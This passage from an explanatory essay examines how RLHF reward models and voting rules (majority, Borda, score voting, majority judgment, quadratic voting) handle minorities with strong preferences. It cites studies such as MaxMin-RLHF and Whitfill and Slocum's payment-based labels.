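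*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which makes its answers slightly better for most customers and much worse for the students who need the money. Suppose the information raises the utility of each of the 20% of customers with low incomes by 10 and lowers the utility of each of the others by 1. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 1.2, but at β = 1 answers that mention it win only 42% of comparisons, and they would still win 42% if the information were worth 1,000 to each low-income customer.

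Strongly affected people can also lose when they belong to a majority. Suppose 55 residents prefer A and 45 prefer B. Five of A's supporters would gain 100 each from A, the other fifty would gain 0.01 each, and B's supporters would gain 2 each from B. A has the larger total gain, by about 500 to 90. At β = 1 it gets only 35% of the choices, because most of its supporters choose almost at random.

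In a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the people who lost out were half the population rather than a minority. The options were numbered from 0 to 1. An option numbered below 0.8 was worth its number to everyone, while one numbered 0.8 or above was worth twice its number to half the people and nothing to the other half. Option 0.9 therefore has a higher average utility than option 0.7, but against randomly chosen options it wins only 50% of comparisons, while option 0.7 wins 80%. The fitted scores followed the win rates and so ranked option 0.7 higher, even though half the people would have gained 1.8 from option 0.9. Nobody in the simulation made mistakes. The scores didn't reflect the large gains because every win counts the same, whatever its size.

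Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that fitted scores rank options by average utility if people's values vary independently around each option's average, with the same distribution for every option, and that distribution isn't too unusual. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition, because customers differ far more about it than about most other content. The researchers also don't think that giving strong preferences their full weight is always better, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

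### What majority labels remove

Many developers keep only the majority's answer for each pair, as Halpern and colleagues report, and this weakens the minority's influence before fitting begins. If annotators answer independently, the minority's view appears in this share of the labels:

| Annotators who hold the minority view | One annotator per pair | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
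| 40% | 40% | 35% | 32% |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| 10% | 10% | 3% | 1% |

When each pair gets the majority label from enough annotators, the minority's share of the labels vanishes and the fitted scores follow the Copeland rule's count of majority wins. In the earlier example where the forty rank B, C, A, this changes the winner from B to A, so putting A last no longer helps them. But majority labels widen the lead of whichever side is ahead, so they can also help a minority. At β = 1 in the 60/40 vote, the forty's preferred option gets 54% of the choices because the sixty make so many mistakes, and majority labels would turn that narrow lead into a clear win.

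Using one annotator per pair doesn't avoid the problem completely. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF follows pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. This is compatible with the Borda result because, when a pair has only one label, the chosen response has 100% of the votes, so counting Borda points is the same as counting contests won. The data then include the minority's view only on pairs that one of its members happens to label, and the reward model has to recover the split by generalising across similar pairs.

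The next stage of training can turn a modest lead into near-total dominance. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe, the trained model's probability of giving a response is proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)}$$

Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving response y, r(y) is the fitted score, and k increases as the penalty for moving away from the starting model weakens. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often and 60% of people prefer the first. Their fitted scores then differ by about 0.41. The trained model gives the majority's answer 60% of the time at k = 1 and 98% of the time at k = 10. With no penalty, it would always give that answer.

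*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) calls this preference collapse and finds that it also occurs in Nash learning. A 40% minority may therefore almost never get the kind of answer it prefers.

### When a tiny minority wins

The earlier result that RLHF's loss can grow exponentially with β comes from a case in which training picks an answer that hardly anyone wants. The example that Gölz and colleagues construct has two groups of users and three kinds of answer. With β = 10, the numbers are:

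| | Answer a | Answer b | Answer c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 0.045% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to everyone else | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.1 | 0.00045 | 0.9995 |
| Wins in 10,000 comparisons with c | 3.5 | 5.0 | |

Answer c comes in at least 88,000 versions, so nearly every comparison involving a or b is with some version of c. Most users strongly prefer c to both. Their chance of choosing a over c is about 0.012%, and their chance of choosing b over c is about 0.005%, so their mild preference for a over b barely affects the win counts. The tiny group almost always chooses b over c but is indifferent between a and c. Its votes give b more wins than a, and therefore a higher fitted score.

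If the developers compared a and b directly, a would win 73% of the time, but that pair is so rare in the data that it has almost no effect on the fit.

The higher score for b would do no harm if the trained model could give answer c. But the starting model almost never gives c, and the limit on how far training can move the model keeps c rare. Training can still shift probability freely between a and b, and RLHF puts nearly all of it on b, even though a would have given users about 220 times as much utility on average.

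The same mechanism harms intense minorities. Most users dislike both a and b so much compared with c that their comparisons fall on the flat part of the curve, where a small difference in value has little effect. The example is extreme, however, because at β = 10 the proof uses a starting model whose probability of giving c is below e^−44,000. A less extreme value might be enough.

### When a majority with strong preferences loses

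Because the Borda rule rewards options that few people rank low, it can also pass over a narrow majority's choice in favour of a compromise. This may be a sensible way to treat a minority, but the ranking doesn't show how much the majority gives up. Suppose everyone reports her ranking honestly and the values are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to each of the sixty | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Value to each of the forty | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
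| Total utility | 92 | 46 | 36 |
| Borda points | 120 | 140 | 40 |

The forty put A last but like it nearly as much as B, while the sixty care a great deal about getting A. Borda still chooses B, which has half of A's total utility. Majority rule would protect the people with strong preferences here, and so would the majority labels that erased the minority's share in the earlier case.

RLHF can even reject a response that wins every majority contest, as in the earlier colour example. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* shows that this conflict doesn't arise if a single Bradley–Terry model describes the whole population's choices, because the response with the highest score then also wins every contest. When there are several options, the combined choices of two groups with opposing strong preferences generally don't fit one such model.

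Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model which scores responses from a fixed set of features may rank y above x even when every annotator prefers x. The model is fitted with one set of weights for all the comparisons, so a feature that appears in many of them can outweigh one that matters in only a few. A chatbot might therefore learn a common preference about style instead of a safety concern that every annotator shares but that rarely comes up.

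### Whether smaller groups care more

These examples show what follows if a group has strong preferences, but not whether smaller groups usually have them. To find out, researchers would need to record which option each person prefers, how strongly, and which group she belongs to. They would then compare the ratio of the two sides' average strengths with the ratio of their sizes.

A minority can care more than the majority, but not by enough to justify reversing the result. Suppose a survey asks people to rate the strength of their preference from 1 to 5, and the 40% minority averages 4.2 while the 60% majority averages 3.5. Even if we treat these numbers as a true common scale, the minority cares only 1.2 times as much, and it would have to care more than 1.5 times as much to outweigh the majority.

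The rating scale can also limit what a study finds. Ratings from 1 to 5 can't produce a ratio above 5, so a 10% minority could never reach the ratio of 9 it needs to outweigh the majority, even if its members' lives depended on the decision. A survey whose top answer is "very strongly" caps the strength people can report, much as a choice does. Researchers will also find intense minorities if they pick disputes that became famous because a small group was desperate.

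In AI research, the most worrying examples often assume that the losing minority is the strongly affected group. Siththaranjan and colleagues invented the Pell Grant case to illustrate a problem, and Gölz and colleagues chose their groups to prove a bound. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) cites studies by Aroyo and colleagues as evidence that preferences vary widely with race, ethnicity, age and gender. This variation is a reason to expect that groups want different things from a chatbot, but not that the smaller groups have stronger preferences.

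A developer could test whether the losing minority cares more by recording which annotator made each comparison and asking how much better one response is than the other. If the people on the losing side of each pair consistently reported larger differences, that would support the charge of bias. The developer would have to allow for annotators who give extreme ratings to everything, but rescaling everyone's ratings to the same range would assume that nobody cares more overall. Referendum experiments with vote budgets offer another measure, because voters can put more votes on the questions they care about. The answer could still differ by subject, so evidence from referendums wouldn't settle whether minorities care more about the length of a chatbot's answers.

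### Whether losses even out over many decisions

Even if the losing side usually cares more, different people may lose each time. Suppose a town of 100 people holds 100 votes, each split 60 to 40, and each resident's side in one vote is unrelated to her side in the others. Nearly everyone will be on the winning side between 50 and 70 times. But if the same 40 people are in the minority every time, they lose all 100 votes.

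Miller calls preferences crosscutting in the first kind of town and reinforcing in the second. If two issues are unrelated and each has a bare majority, only slightly more than a quarter of voters are on the winning side both times. With three issues, it may be that nobody wins every time. Miller argues that shifting majorities can make majority rule less troubling, because "the majority" is no longer one group that governs another.

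In Miller's earlier example of the Anscombe paradox, three of five voters lose on two of three issues, each on a different pair. He notes that this result is less surprising once we see that a different majority wins each vote.

When the majority changes from vote to vote, the losses are spread among more people but are no smaller overall. In the pub example, every customer lost equally often, and all of them would still have been better off if the minority had won each vote.

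Whether a minority that always votes together tends to lose depends on whether the other voters are united against it. Suppose twenty residents of a town vote as a bloc and the other eighty each choose at random. The eighty usually split almost evenly, so the bloc's side wins about 98% of the time, while each of the others wins about half the time. If the eighty start voting together against the bloc, it loses every time. A language minority facing a single majority language is therefore in a much worse position than an equally united group of cyclists among people who disagree about most things.

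With chatbots, there is less reason to expect losses to even out. Someone who prefers short answers wants them for nearly every question she asks. If the reward model learns that most annotators prefer long ones, she loses in one conversation after another. She may be in the majority on other matters, such as tone, but those wins make up for her losses only if they matter about as much to her. A group with few annotators may lose on most matters, even if it makes up a large share of the chatbot's users.

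### Protecting the worst-served group

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues studied how fitting one reward model to everybody affects a minority. They proved a lower bound on how badly such a model serves a group. The bound rises as the group's choices become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks. They then ran two experiments with simulated preferences.

In the first experiment, a classifier labelled 80% of the comparisons in favour of film reviews with positive sentiment, and a length rule labelled the other 20% in favour of short ones. After ordinary RLHF, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority labels favoured.

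In the second, GPT-4 played annotators from two groups with different instructions, and the researchers varied the mix. The last column here weights each group's accuracy by its size:

| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Accuracy weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 69% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 65% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% | 69% |
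| 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 69% |

At 10:1, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. A developer who looked only at accuracy for the average annotator would miss this, because that accuracy is the same at 10:1 as at 1:1.

Their remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, starts with several reward models. It assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts her choices, refits each model to its assigned annotators, and repeats. With two groups, this sorted all the annotators correctly after four rounds. The method then trains the language model in steps, each time improving its answers for whichever group currently has the lowest expected score.

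The researchers tested the result on Tulu2-7B, an open model, with GPT-4 as the judge. Across three datasets, answers for the second group beat the original model's 56% to 60% of the time after MaxMin training, and 45% to 46% of the time after ordinary RLHF on a 10:1 mix. With only 50 test prompts, chance could explain part of the gap on any one dataset, but the second group did better under MaxMin on all three. The first group also did slightly better under MaxMin.

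This is good evidence that a single reward model can fail to reflect a minority's preferences, but it doesn't show how strongly real minorities feel, because the researchers made up the groups. MaxMin doesn't measure strength of preference either. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores leaves its comparisons unchanged but can change which group appears worst off, so someone has to choose a zero point for each group.

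Suppose we apply the same principle to the 60/40 vote and set each person's less preferred option at zero. If the town chooses by lottery and picks the pool with probability p, each of the sixty expects to gain p and each of the forty expects to gain 3(1 − p). The smaller of these gains is largest when p is 0.75, and everyone then expects to gain 0.75. That is better for the forty than majority rule, but the sixty, who care less, get their way three times as often as the forty. The result would be the same if the groups were ninety-nine people and one.

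Later work gives developers more ways to protect groups. They could train separate lotteries for overlapping groups. They could also collect two comparisons per person and use them to pursue equality as well as average utility, provided Ge and colleagues' assumption about a common scale holds.

Siththaranjan and colleagues had already tried a method that doesn't need to identify groups. Their reward model estimates a range of scores for each response instead of a single score, and the range is wide when annotators' choices conflict. They used Anthropic's data, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness, and tested the model on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. When they scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range, the figure fell to 13%, while accuracy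 in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. This works like a partial veto for whoever objects most. But the ranges are estimated from the same comparisons, which don't record how strongly annotators felt, so the veto may protect people from a trivial annoyance as firmly as from a serious harm.

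## Asking people to rate or price their preferences

If comparisons don't record how strongly people feel, one remedy is to ask them. Voters could score the options instead of choosing one, and annotators could say how much better one answer is than another. The first problem is that voters have an incentive to exaggerate.

### Why free claims bring back majority rule

Suppose the town asks everyone to score the pool and the library from 0 to 10 and builds whichever gets the higher total. If everyone is honest, each of the sixty might give the pool 6 and the library 5, and each of the forty might give the library 8 and the pool 5. The library wins by 620 to 560. But any of the sixty can widen her gap from 1 point to 10 by giving the pool 10 and the library 0. If seven of them do so, the pool wins by 3 points. The forty can exaggerate too, and if all 100 people give their own side 10 and the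 other side 0, the pool wins by 600 to 400, which is the same as a majority vote with each vote counted as 10 points.

Other kinds of message, such as essays or sums of money that nobody will have to pay, have the same problem. Let p be the chance that the library wins if a resident sends a particular message, given what she expects other people to do. If she gains s from the library, the message is worth s × p to her. For any positive s, the message with the highest p also has the highest s × p. A resident who would gain 3 and one who would gain 0.01 therefore have the same best message, so the town can't tell them apart under any rule while messages are free.

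Exaggeration is a strong argument for collecting only a choice. When everybody exaggerates, scores give the same winner as simple votes, and when only some people do, they get more influence than those who answer honestly. Schmitz and Tröger prove that if people's gains are independent of each other and neither option is favoured in advance, majority rule is at least as good as any other rule that treats voters alike and gives them no reason to lie. *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules* (Azrieli and Kim, 2014) shows that the best weights for a weighted majority rule depend on how much each person can be expected to gain, so these rules don't rely on anyone's claims either.

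Officials could discourage exaggeration by penalising strong claims. Kwiek (2017), in *Efficient Voting with Penalties*, studies penalties that hurt the person making the claim and benefit nobody, such as a long wait in a queue. Suppose two people would each gain 1 from A and a third would gain 3 from B. Anyone may cast three votes instead of one by accepting a penalty equivalent to losing 2. Only the third person finds this worthwhile, so B wins. The group gains 3 from B but loses 2 to the penalty, which leaves it with 1, whereas an ordinary vote would have chosen A and given it 2. If the third person stood to gain 10 from B, the penalty would be worthwhile for the group. Kwiek likewise finds that penalties make sense only when people differ widely in how much they care. Charging money instead may not avoid the waste. *Why Voting?* proves that if a rule treats voters alike and makes honesty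 each voter's best choice whatever others do, the organisers can't return any of the money to the voters.

### How a third option makes honesty possible

With three options, a voter who overstates one gap may have to understate another. If she claims that her second choice is nearly as good as her first, she makes it more likely to beat her last choice, but also more likely to beat her favourite.

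Kim uses this trade-off to design a rule that gets honest information about strength. In his example, two people choose among three options, and all rankings are equally likely. Each person values her favourite at 1 and her last choice at 0, and her value for the middle option is equally likely to be anywhere in between. The Borda rule in effect gives every middle option half a point. Kim's rule gives it about 0.85 points if she says it is close to her favourite and about 0.35 if she says it isn't. If the other person answers honestly, her chances work out as follows:

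| What she says about her second choice | First choice wins | Second choice wins | Last choice wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the first | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Not close | 67% | 27% | 6% |

Someone who values her second choice at 0.9 can expect 0.95 if she says it is close and 0.91 if she says it isn't. For someone who values it at 0.3, the figures are 0.67 and 0.75. Both do best by telling the truth. Kim draws the line between "close" and "not close" at about 0.71, where the two answers are equally good.

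The rule raises the pair's total expected utility by about 3%, from 1.58 under the Borda rule to 1.63. Kim proves that in groups of five or more, some honest rule that uses strength does better than every rule based on rankings alone, if all rankings are equally likely and people's values are independent and follow the same pattern.

The first of those conditions is hard to meet, since voters usually know which candidates are popular. If everyone expects B and C to be the main contenders, someone who prefers A but likes B almost as much has a reason to put B at the top, even under the Borda rule. Honesty under Kim's rule is also the best strategy only when other voters are honest.

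Kim's rule helps with one of the two kinds of lost information. It collects evidence about which of a person's own preferences is stronger, but nobody can report that she cares more overall, because everyone has the same range from 0 to 1. The shared range also lets Kim call the rule an improvement without comparing people, since everyone is in the same position beforehand and everyone's expected utility rises.

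### Score voting and the majority's consent

Score voting, also called range voting, lets each voter give every candidate a number and elects the candidate with the highest total. Approval voting is the version in which the only scores are 0 and 1. Critics object that a candidate can lose under either system even though more than half of the voters like her best.

In *Score Voting, Approval Voting, and Majority Rule*, the Center for Election Science, an American advocacy group, defends both systems. It replies that a majority can always get its way by "bullet voting", giving support only to its favourite. If a majority doesn't do this, the Center argues, its members must be almost indifferent between the candidates, so their defeat is not a serious problem.

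The first part of the reply is correct, as the 600 to 400 result shows, but the second part isn't always. Suppose all 100 residents care equally, and each would honestly give her preferred building 10 and the other 6. If everyone is honest, the pool wins 840 to 760. If the forty who prefer the library instead give the pool 0, the library wins 760 to 600. The sixty aren't nearly indifferent, since their honest scores differ by 4 points out of 10. They lose because they answered honestly and the forty didn't. They could have won by lowering the library's score to 3, but they would have had to foresee the exaggeration.

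Accepting this reply also means conceding a good deal to defenders of majority rule. If a majority can overrule an intense minority whenever it insists, the minority wins only with the majority's consent. A way to give that consent is still useful, because the sixty might be happy to let the library go ahead, much as Mr Smith's friends might let him choose the evening's entertainment, and an ordinary ballot gives them no way to say so.

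A voting system can encourage people to lie about who their favourite is, as well as to exaggerate. The Center's example is the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, which used instant-runoff voting, a system that repeatedly eliminates the weakest candidate and transfers that candidate's votes. The Progressive Bob Kiss won, although voters preferred the Democrat Andy Montroll to him by 54% to 46%. Republican voters could have elected Montroll, their second choice, by ranking him above their own candidate. Under score voting, voters never have a reason to give their favourite less than the top score.

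### Majority judgment

Balinski and Laraki (2017), in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*, object that the numbers in score voting have no agreed meaning. Any voter who hasn't already given an extreme score can also shift the average by exaggerating. Their alternative, majority judgment, replaces numbers with words and averages with medians.

Each voter grades every candidate on a scale such as Excellent, Very Good, Good, Fair, Poor and To Reject. A candidate's majority-grade is her median grade, so at least half the voters gave her that grade or better and at least half gave her that grade or worse. The candidate with the highest majority-grade wins. If two candidates share the highest majority-grade, the voters who graded each candidate above it and below it are counted, which gives four groups. If the largest group graded a candidate above the majority-grade, she wins, and if it graded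 her below, she loses. In a poll before the 2012 French presidential election, François Hollande and François Bayrou both had a majority-grade of Good. The largest group was the 45% who graded Hollande above Good, so he finished first.

A median is harder to manipulate than an average. A voter who has already graded a candidate above the median can't raise the median by giving an even higher grade. Balinski and Laraki prove that when a voter prefers the candidate who is behind, she may be able to improve that candidate's result or worsen the rival's, but never both.

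They also present majority judgment as an answer to Dahl's problem of a mild majority facing an intense minority. Their example has seven voters:

| | Four voters who prefer A | Three voters who prefer B | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades for A | Very Good, Good, Fair, Poor | Fair, Poor, To Reject | Fair |
| Grades for B | Good, Fair, Poor, To Reject | Excellent, Very Good, Very Good | Good |

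Each member of the majority puts A one grade above B, while the minority puts B three or four grades above A. Majority rule elects A, but majority judgment elects B.

But the intense minority doesn't always win. Suppose each of the sixty grades the pool Good and the library Fair, and each of the forty grades the library Excellent and the pool Poor. The pool's median is Good and the library's is Fair, so the pool wins. Balinski and Laraki give a similar case and accept the result. They call two candidates polarised if no voter grades both of them higher than another voter does, and they prove that majority judgment then agrees with majority rule. They consider this an advantage, because voters are most tempted to manipulate when the electorate is polarised.

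Now suppose the sixty disagree about how good the two buildings are. Thirty grade the pool Very Good and the library Good, while the other thirty grade the pool Fair and the library Poor. The forty grade both as before. The pool's median falls to Fair, the library's rises to Good, and the library wins, even though each of the sixty still prefers the pool by one grade. Majority judgment sometimes favours an intense minority, but the outcome can depend on how the majority's grades are spread rather than on how strongly anyone prefers one building to the other.

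The case for grades is more persuasive when one candidate has better grades at every level. Balinski and Laraki (2015), in *Majority Measures*, give this example:

| Share of voters | Grade for A | Grade for B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Very Good | Acceptable |
| 30% | Very Good | Poor |
| 36% | Acceptable | Very Good |
| 24% | Poor | Acceptable |

B wins a majority vote by 60 to 40. But A has more grades of Very Good (40% against 36%) and fewer of Poor (24% against 30%). A has the higher total whatever numbers we give the three grades, as long as better grades get larger numbers. Balinski and Laraki think a rule that elects B here is plainly wrong. Like Sen's partial comparisons, their argument doesn't depend on knowing exactly how one person's feelings compare with another's.

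It does need the words to mean the same thing to everyone. Balinski and Laraki also insist that grades measure a candidate's merit, not a voter's satisfaction with the result. In 2002, left-wing French voters were delighted when Jacques Chirac defeated the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen, but most would probably have graded Chirac only Fair or Poor. Their grades would not have shown how much they cared about his victory, so a utilitarian could not use them to add up voters' gains.

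Majority judgment also leaves voters an incentive to exaggerate. If the two members of the majority who graded B Good and Fair both change their grades to To Reject, B's median drops to Poor and A wins. Balinski and Laraki reply that, at worst, widespread manipulation brings back the majority's choice, and the Center for Election Science's reply is similar. That outcome limits what either system can do for a minority that faces determined opponents.

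### How "much better" enters a reward model

Paid annotators usually have less reason to exaggerate than voters. They earn the same wage whichever answer wins, and most will never notice the effect of one label on a chatbot. Inconsistent use of the scale is a bigger problem, since one annotator may say "much better" where another would say "slightly better".

A developer who collects such labels has to decide how they should affect training. Meta did this with a margin when it trained the reward models for Llama 2 in 2023. Its annotators chose one response and then said how much better it was, on a four-level scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. The training penalty for each pair became

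$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}) - m\big)$$

where the margin m is larger for stronger preferences. If the chosen response scores 2 higher, a margin of 1 raises the penalty from 0.13 to 0.31 and a margin of 3 raises it to 1.31, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. The margin improved accuracy mainly on pairs where one response was clearly better. Meta dropped it for Llama 3 in 2024, because it helped less as the amount of data grew.

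In 2024, researchers at Nvidia instead multiplied the whole penalty by the strength of the preference when training on their HelpSteer2 data. A mistake on a "much better" pair then counted three times as much as one on a "slightly better" pair. In their tests, this worked somewhat better than a margin.

The two methods can give opposite results when people disagree. Suppose the sixty say A is slightly better, the forty say B is much better, and the developer has unlimited data on this one pair:

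| How the labels affect training | Score of A minus score of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Strength ignored | 0.41 | A |
| Margins of 1 and 3 | 0.40 | A |
| Penalties multiplied by 1 and 3 | −0.69 | B |

Margins hardly help the forty, because there is a limit to how hard each label can pull on the scores. When A and B have equal scores, a label with a margin of 3 pulls only 1.3 times as hard as one with a margin of 1, and the forty need a factor of 1.5. Even a label with an enormous margin pulls at most twice as hard as one with no margin, so a minority smaller than a third can never win this way. Multiplying the penalty has no such limit. It works like giving three votes to each of the forty, so the result follows the total gains of 120 and 60.

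However, the developer chose the factor of three. The annotators only said "much better", which needn't mean three times as much as "slightly better". Whitfill and Slocum criticize rating scales in general for the same reason. A rating of 5 out of 5 doesn't mean five times as much as a rating of 1, so a developer can't use such ratings to decide how many small improvements are worth one large one.

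### Asking what an improvement is worth in money

Whitfill and Slocum ask for a sum of money instead, because $5 is worth five times as much as $1. They hired five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and Upwork freelancers with labelling experience, for about $15 an hour plus bonuses. The labellers compared pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena and from Anthropic's data. For each pair, they chose the better answer and stated the most they would happily pay to get it instead of the worse one. Some labels used another unit, in which a reference improvement counted as 1. The labellers made over 25,000 judgements, and reported that stating a value took only 6% to 10% longer than just choosing an answer.

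Whitfill and Slocum then look for scores whose differences match the stated payments as closely as possible. If $w_i$ is the payment for moving from response $y_i$ to response $y_i'$ on prompt $x_i$, training minimises

$$\sum_i \big(r(x_i,y_i')-r(x_i,y_i)-w_i\big)^2$$

When people give different answers about the same pair, the score difference that minimises the squared error is the average of their answers. If the sixty would each pay 1 for A and the forty would each pay 3 for B, B scores 0.6 higher than A. This equals the difference in average utility if a payment of 1 means the same gain for everyone. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough honest data on every prompt and pair of responses, this method always leads to the most preferred model available.

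Most of their tests compare two ways of training a language model directly on the labels, without first fitting a separate reward model. The standard way, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses only which response the labeller chose, while their version uses the payment. Trade-offs between prompts do arise in ordinary DPO training. In one run, performance improved overall, but by the end it had become worse on 27 of the 100 test prompts they followed.

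Their first experiment is the most direct test. A labeller saw two models that gave different answers to only three prompts. She judged the answers one prompt at a time, with payments, and then said which model she preferred as a whole. Across 401 cases, the payment method favoured a model she liked at least as much as the other in 90.3%, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The payment method was right in 44 of these and DPO in 16. Both counts include 12 cases in which the labeller liked the models equally, so either answer counted as right.

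This is good evidence that stated payments contain information about a labeller's priorities that her choices don't. The advantage may be smaller in ordinary use, though, because Whitfill and Slocum tried several ways of organising the labelling in a pilot and expanded the one that gave promising results. The same person also supplied both the payments and the final verdict, so she may have tried to keep them consistent.

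In the second experiment, an existing reward model replaced the human judge. DPO used only which response the judge scored higher, while the payment method also used the size of the difference. Mistral-7B, a small language model, reached an average score about 50% higher with the payment method than with DPO. It also scored higher after 2,000 training steps with the payment method than after more than 14,000 with DPO. Because the simulated judge reported every difference perfectly, the experiment shows how valuable accurate information about strength would be but doesn't test how accurate people's answers are.

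The third experiment used the real payments with the same training setup:

| Measure | DPO | Payment method |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, with pairs weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, with pairs weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
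| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The payment method loses accuracy on style and gains some on substance, as Whitfill and Slocum intended. The gains are small, and Whitfill and Slocum report no margins of error for them. The results also depend heavily on how closely training keeps the model to its starting point. With a looser limit, the payment method favours the preferred response 65% of the time and DPO 50%. With a tighter limit, both figures fall to 34%.

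### What the payments measure

Nobody in the study had to pay. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that finds no major difference between real and hypothetical payments, but it matters more whether people inflate some answers more than others. If a labeller doubles every amount, the developer can divide by two and lose nothing. If she names large sums for safety because that seems the respectable answer, and realistic ones for style, her answers will overstate how much style she would give up for safety. Bonuses depended on agreement with other labellers, which could also discourage her from reporting unusual priorities.

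When several labellers judged the same small set of pairs, they agreed about 67% of the time. Random error in the payments may average out over thousands of pairs, but consistent differences between labellers don't. With only five labellers, one person's habits can have a large effect on the result.

How much people will pay also depends on their wealth. A rich labeller may offer $20 for an improvement and a poor one only $2, even if they value it equally. To correct for this, Whitfill and Slocum divide the amounts each labeller states by the standard deviation of those amounts. A labeller who states $2, $4 and $6 for three improvements then gets the same scores as one who states $20, $40 and $60.

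The adjustment is right if the second labeller is richer or simply likes large numbers. But if she really cares ten times as much about all three improvements, it removes the information that utilitarians want. In the 60/40 vote, suppose the 40 people in the minority state payments three times as large as the majority's on every question they answer. After the division, everyone's payment for this pair is the same size, and A wins by 60 to 40. The minority's stronger preference still counts only if this pair matters unusually much to them compared with the other pairs they judge. The same scaling problem arises when each person's preferences are put on a range from 0 to 1.

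Whitfill and Slocum justify the division with a theorem that multiplying all the scores by the same positive number leaves a preference unchanged. That holds for one person's preference, but a developer who pools several people's payments and divides each person's by a different number changes how much weight each person gets.

They can defend the step because they aren't trying to combine different people's interests. They say they want to optimise the developer's preference, and so don't face a problem of social choice. The five labellers are like five thermometers that measure the same thing on different scales, and a developer who puts them on one scale overrides nobody. On that reading, the payments help her decide how many improvements in style are worth one corrected medical error, but they don't show whether the forty people in a town would gain more from the library than the sixty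 would from the pool.

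## Quadratic voting and other vote budgets

People who use quadratic voting pay for their votes, either in money or in credits they could have used on another issue, whereas Whitfill and Slocum's labellers only named sums of money. Casting v votes costs v², so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. The rising price discourages a resident who barely cares about the library from voting as if she cared enormously.

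### Why the price is the square of the votes

Suppose winning is worth $200 to each of the sixty people who want the pool and $600 to each of the forty who want the library. Everyone expects a close result and thinks each vote she buys will raise her side's chance of winning by one percentage point. An extra vote is then worth $2 to each pool supporter and $6 to each library supporter.

Someone with v votes pays about 2v dollars for the next one, because the total cost, v², rises at that rate. She keeps buying until the next vote costs as much as it is worth to her. If the town sells fractions of a vote, each of the sixty stops at one vote and pays $1, and each of the forty stops at three and pays $9. The library wins by 120 votes to 60, and the two groups' total gains are in the same proportion.

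In general, let s be what winning is worth to a voter and let q be how much one more vote raises her side's chance of winning. She buys

$$v = \frac{qs}{2}$$

votes. If q is the same for everybody, votes are proportional to strength of preference and the side with the larger total gain wins. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, note that only a quadratic price has this property. If v votes cost v³, votes would rise only with the square root of strength, and each of the forty would have to care more than 2.25 times as much as each of the sixty to win, instead of 1.5 times. If every vote cost the same, anyone who valued a vote above the price would keep buying, and everyone else would buy none.

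In 2012, the economist Glen Weyl proposed this rule for choices between two options. In *Quadratic voting and the public good*, Posner and Weyl trace the idea to earlier work on public goods by Groves and Ledyard and by Hylland and Zeckhauser.

The town in the example collects $420. *One Man, One Bid* (Goeree and Zhang, 2016) proposes giving each voter a rebate equal to the average of what the others paid, which here is about $4.20. Each of the sixty ends up about $3.20 richer and each of the forty about $4.80 poorer, so the losing side gets some compensation. A voter's own payment doesn't affect her rebate, so the rebate gives her no reason to buy more or fewer votes. The earlier result that organisers can't return the money doesn't apply here, because it covers only rules under which honesty is best whatever other people do. Under quadratic voting, how many votes a person should buy depends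 on how close she expects the result to be.

### What Lalley and Weyl proved

The example assumed that everyone sees the same chance that their vote will matter. In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2014) asked what happens when voters work out that chance for themselves. In their model, people choose between two options and pay for votes with money. Each person's gain or loss is drawn independently from a bounded distribution that everyone knows. Nobody colludes, and a vote very close to a tie produces an outcome somewhere between the two options. Lalley and Weyl prove that the expected welfare loss, as a share of what is at stake, shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows.

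If neither option has an advantage in average utility beforehand, people buy votes almost exactly in proportion to how much they care. The number each person buys falls slowly as the electorate grows, by about half when there are sixteen times as many voters.

Even if everyone knows that one option, say the library, has the higher average utility, it isn't certain to win. If it were, its supporters would buy so few votes that a single determined opponent could buy the election cheaply. In equilibrium, the supporters together buy just enough votes to deter all but the most extreme opponents. Such an opponent could still overturn the result, but the chance that there is one is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the electorate.

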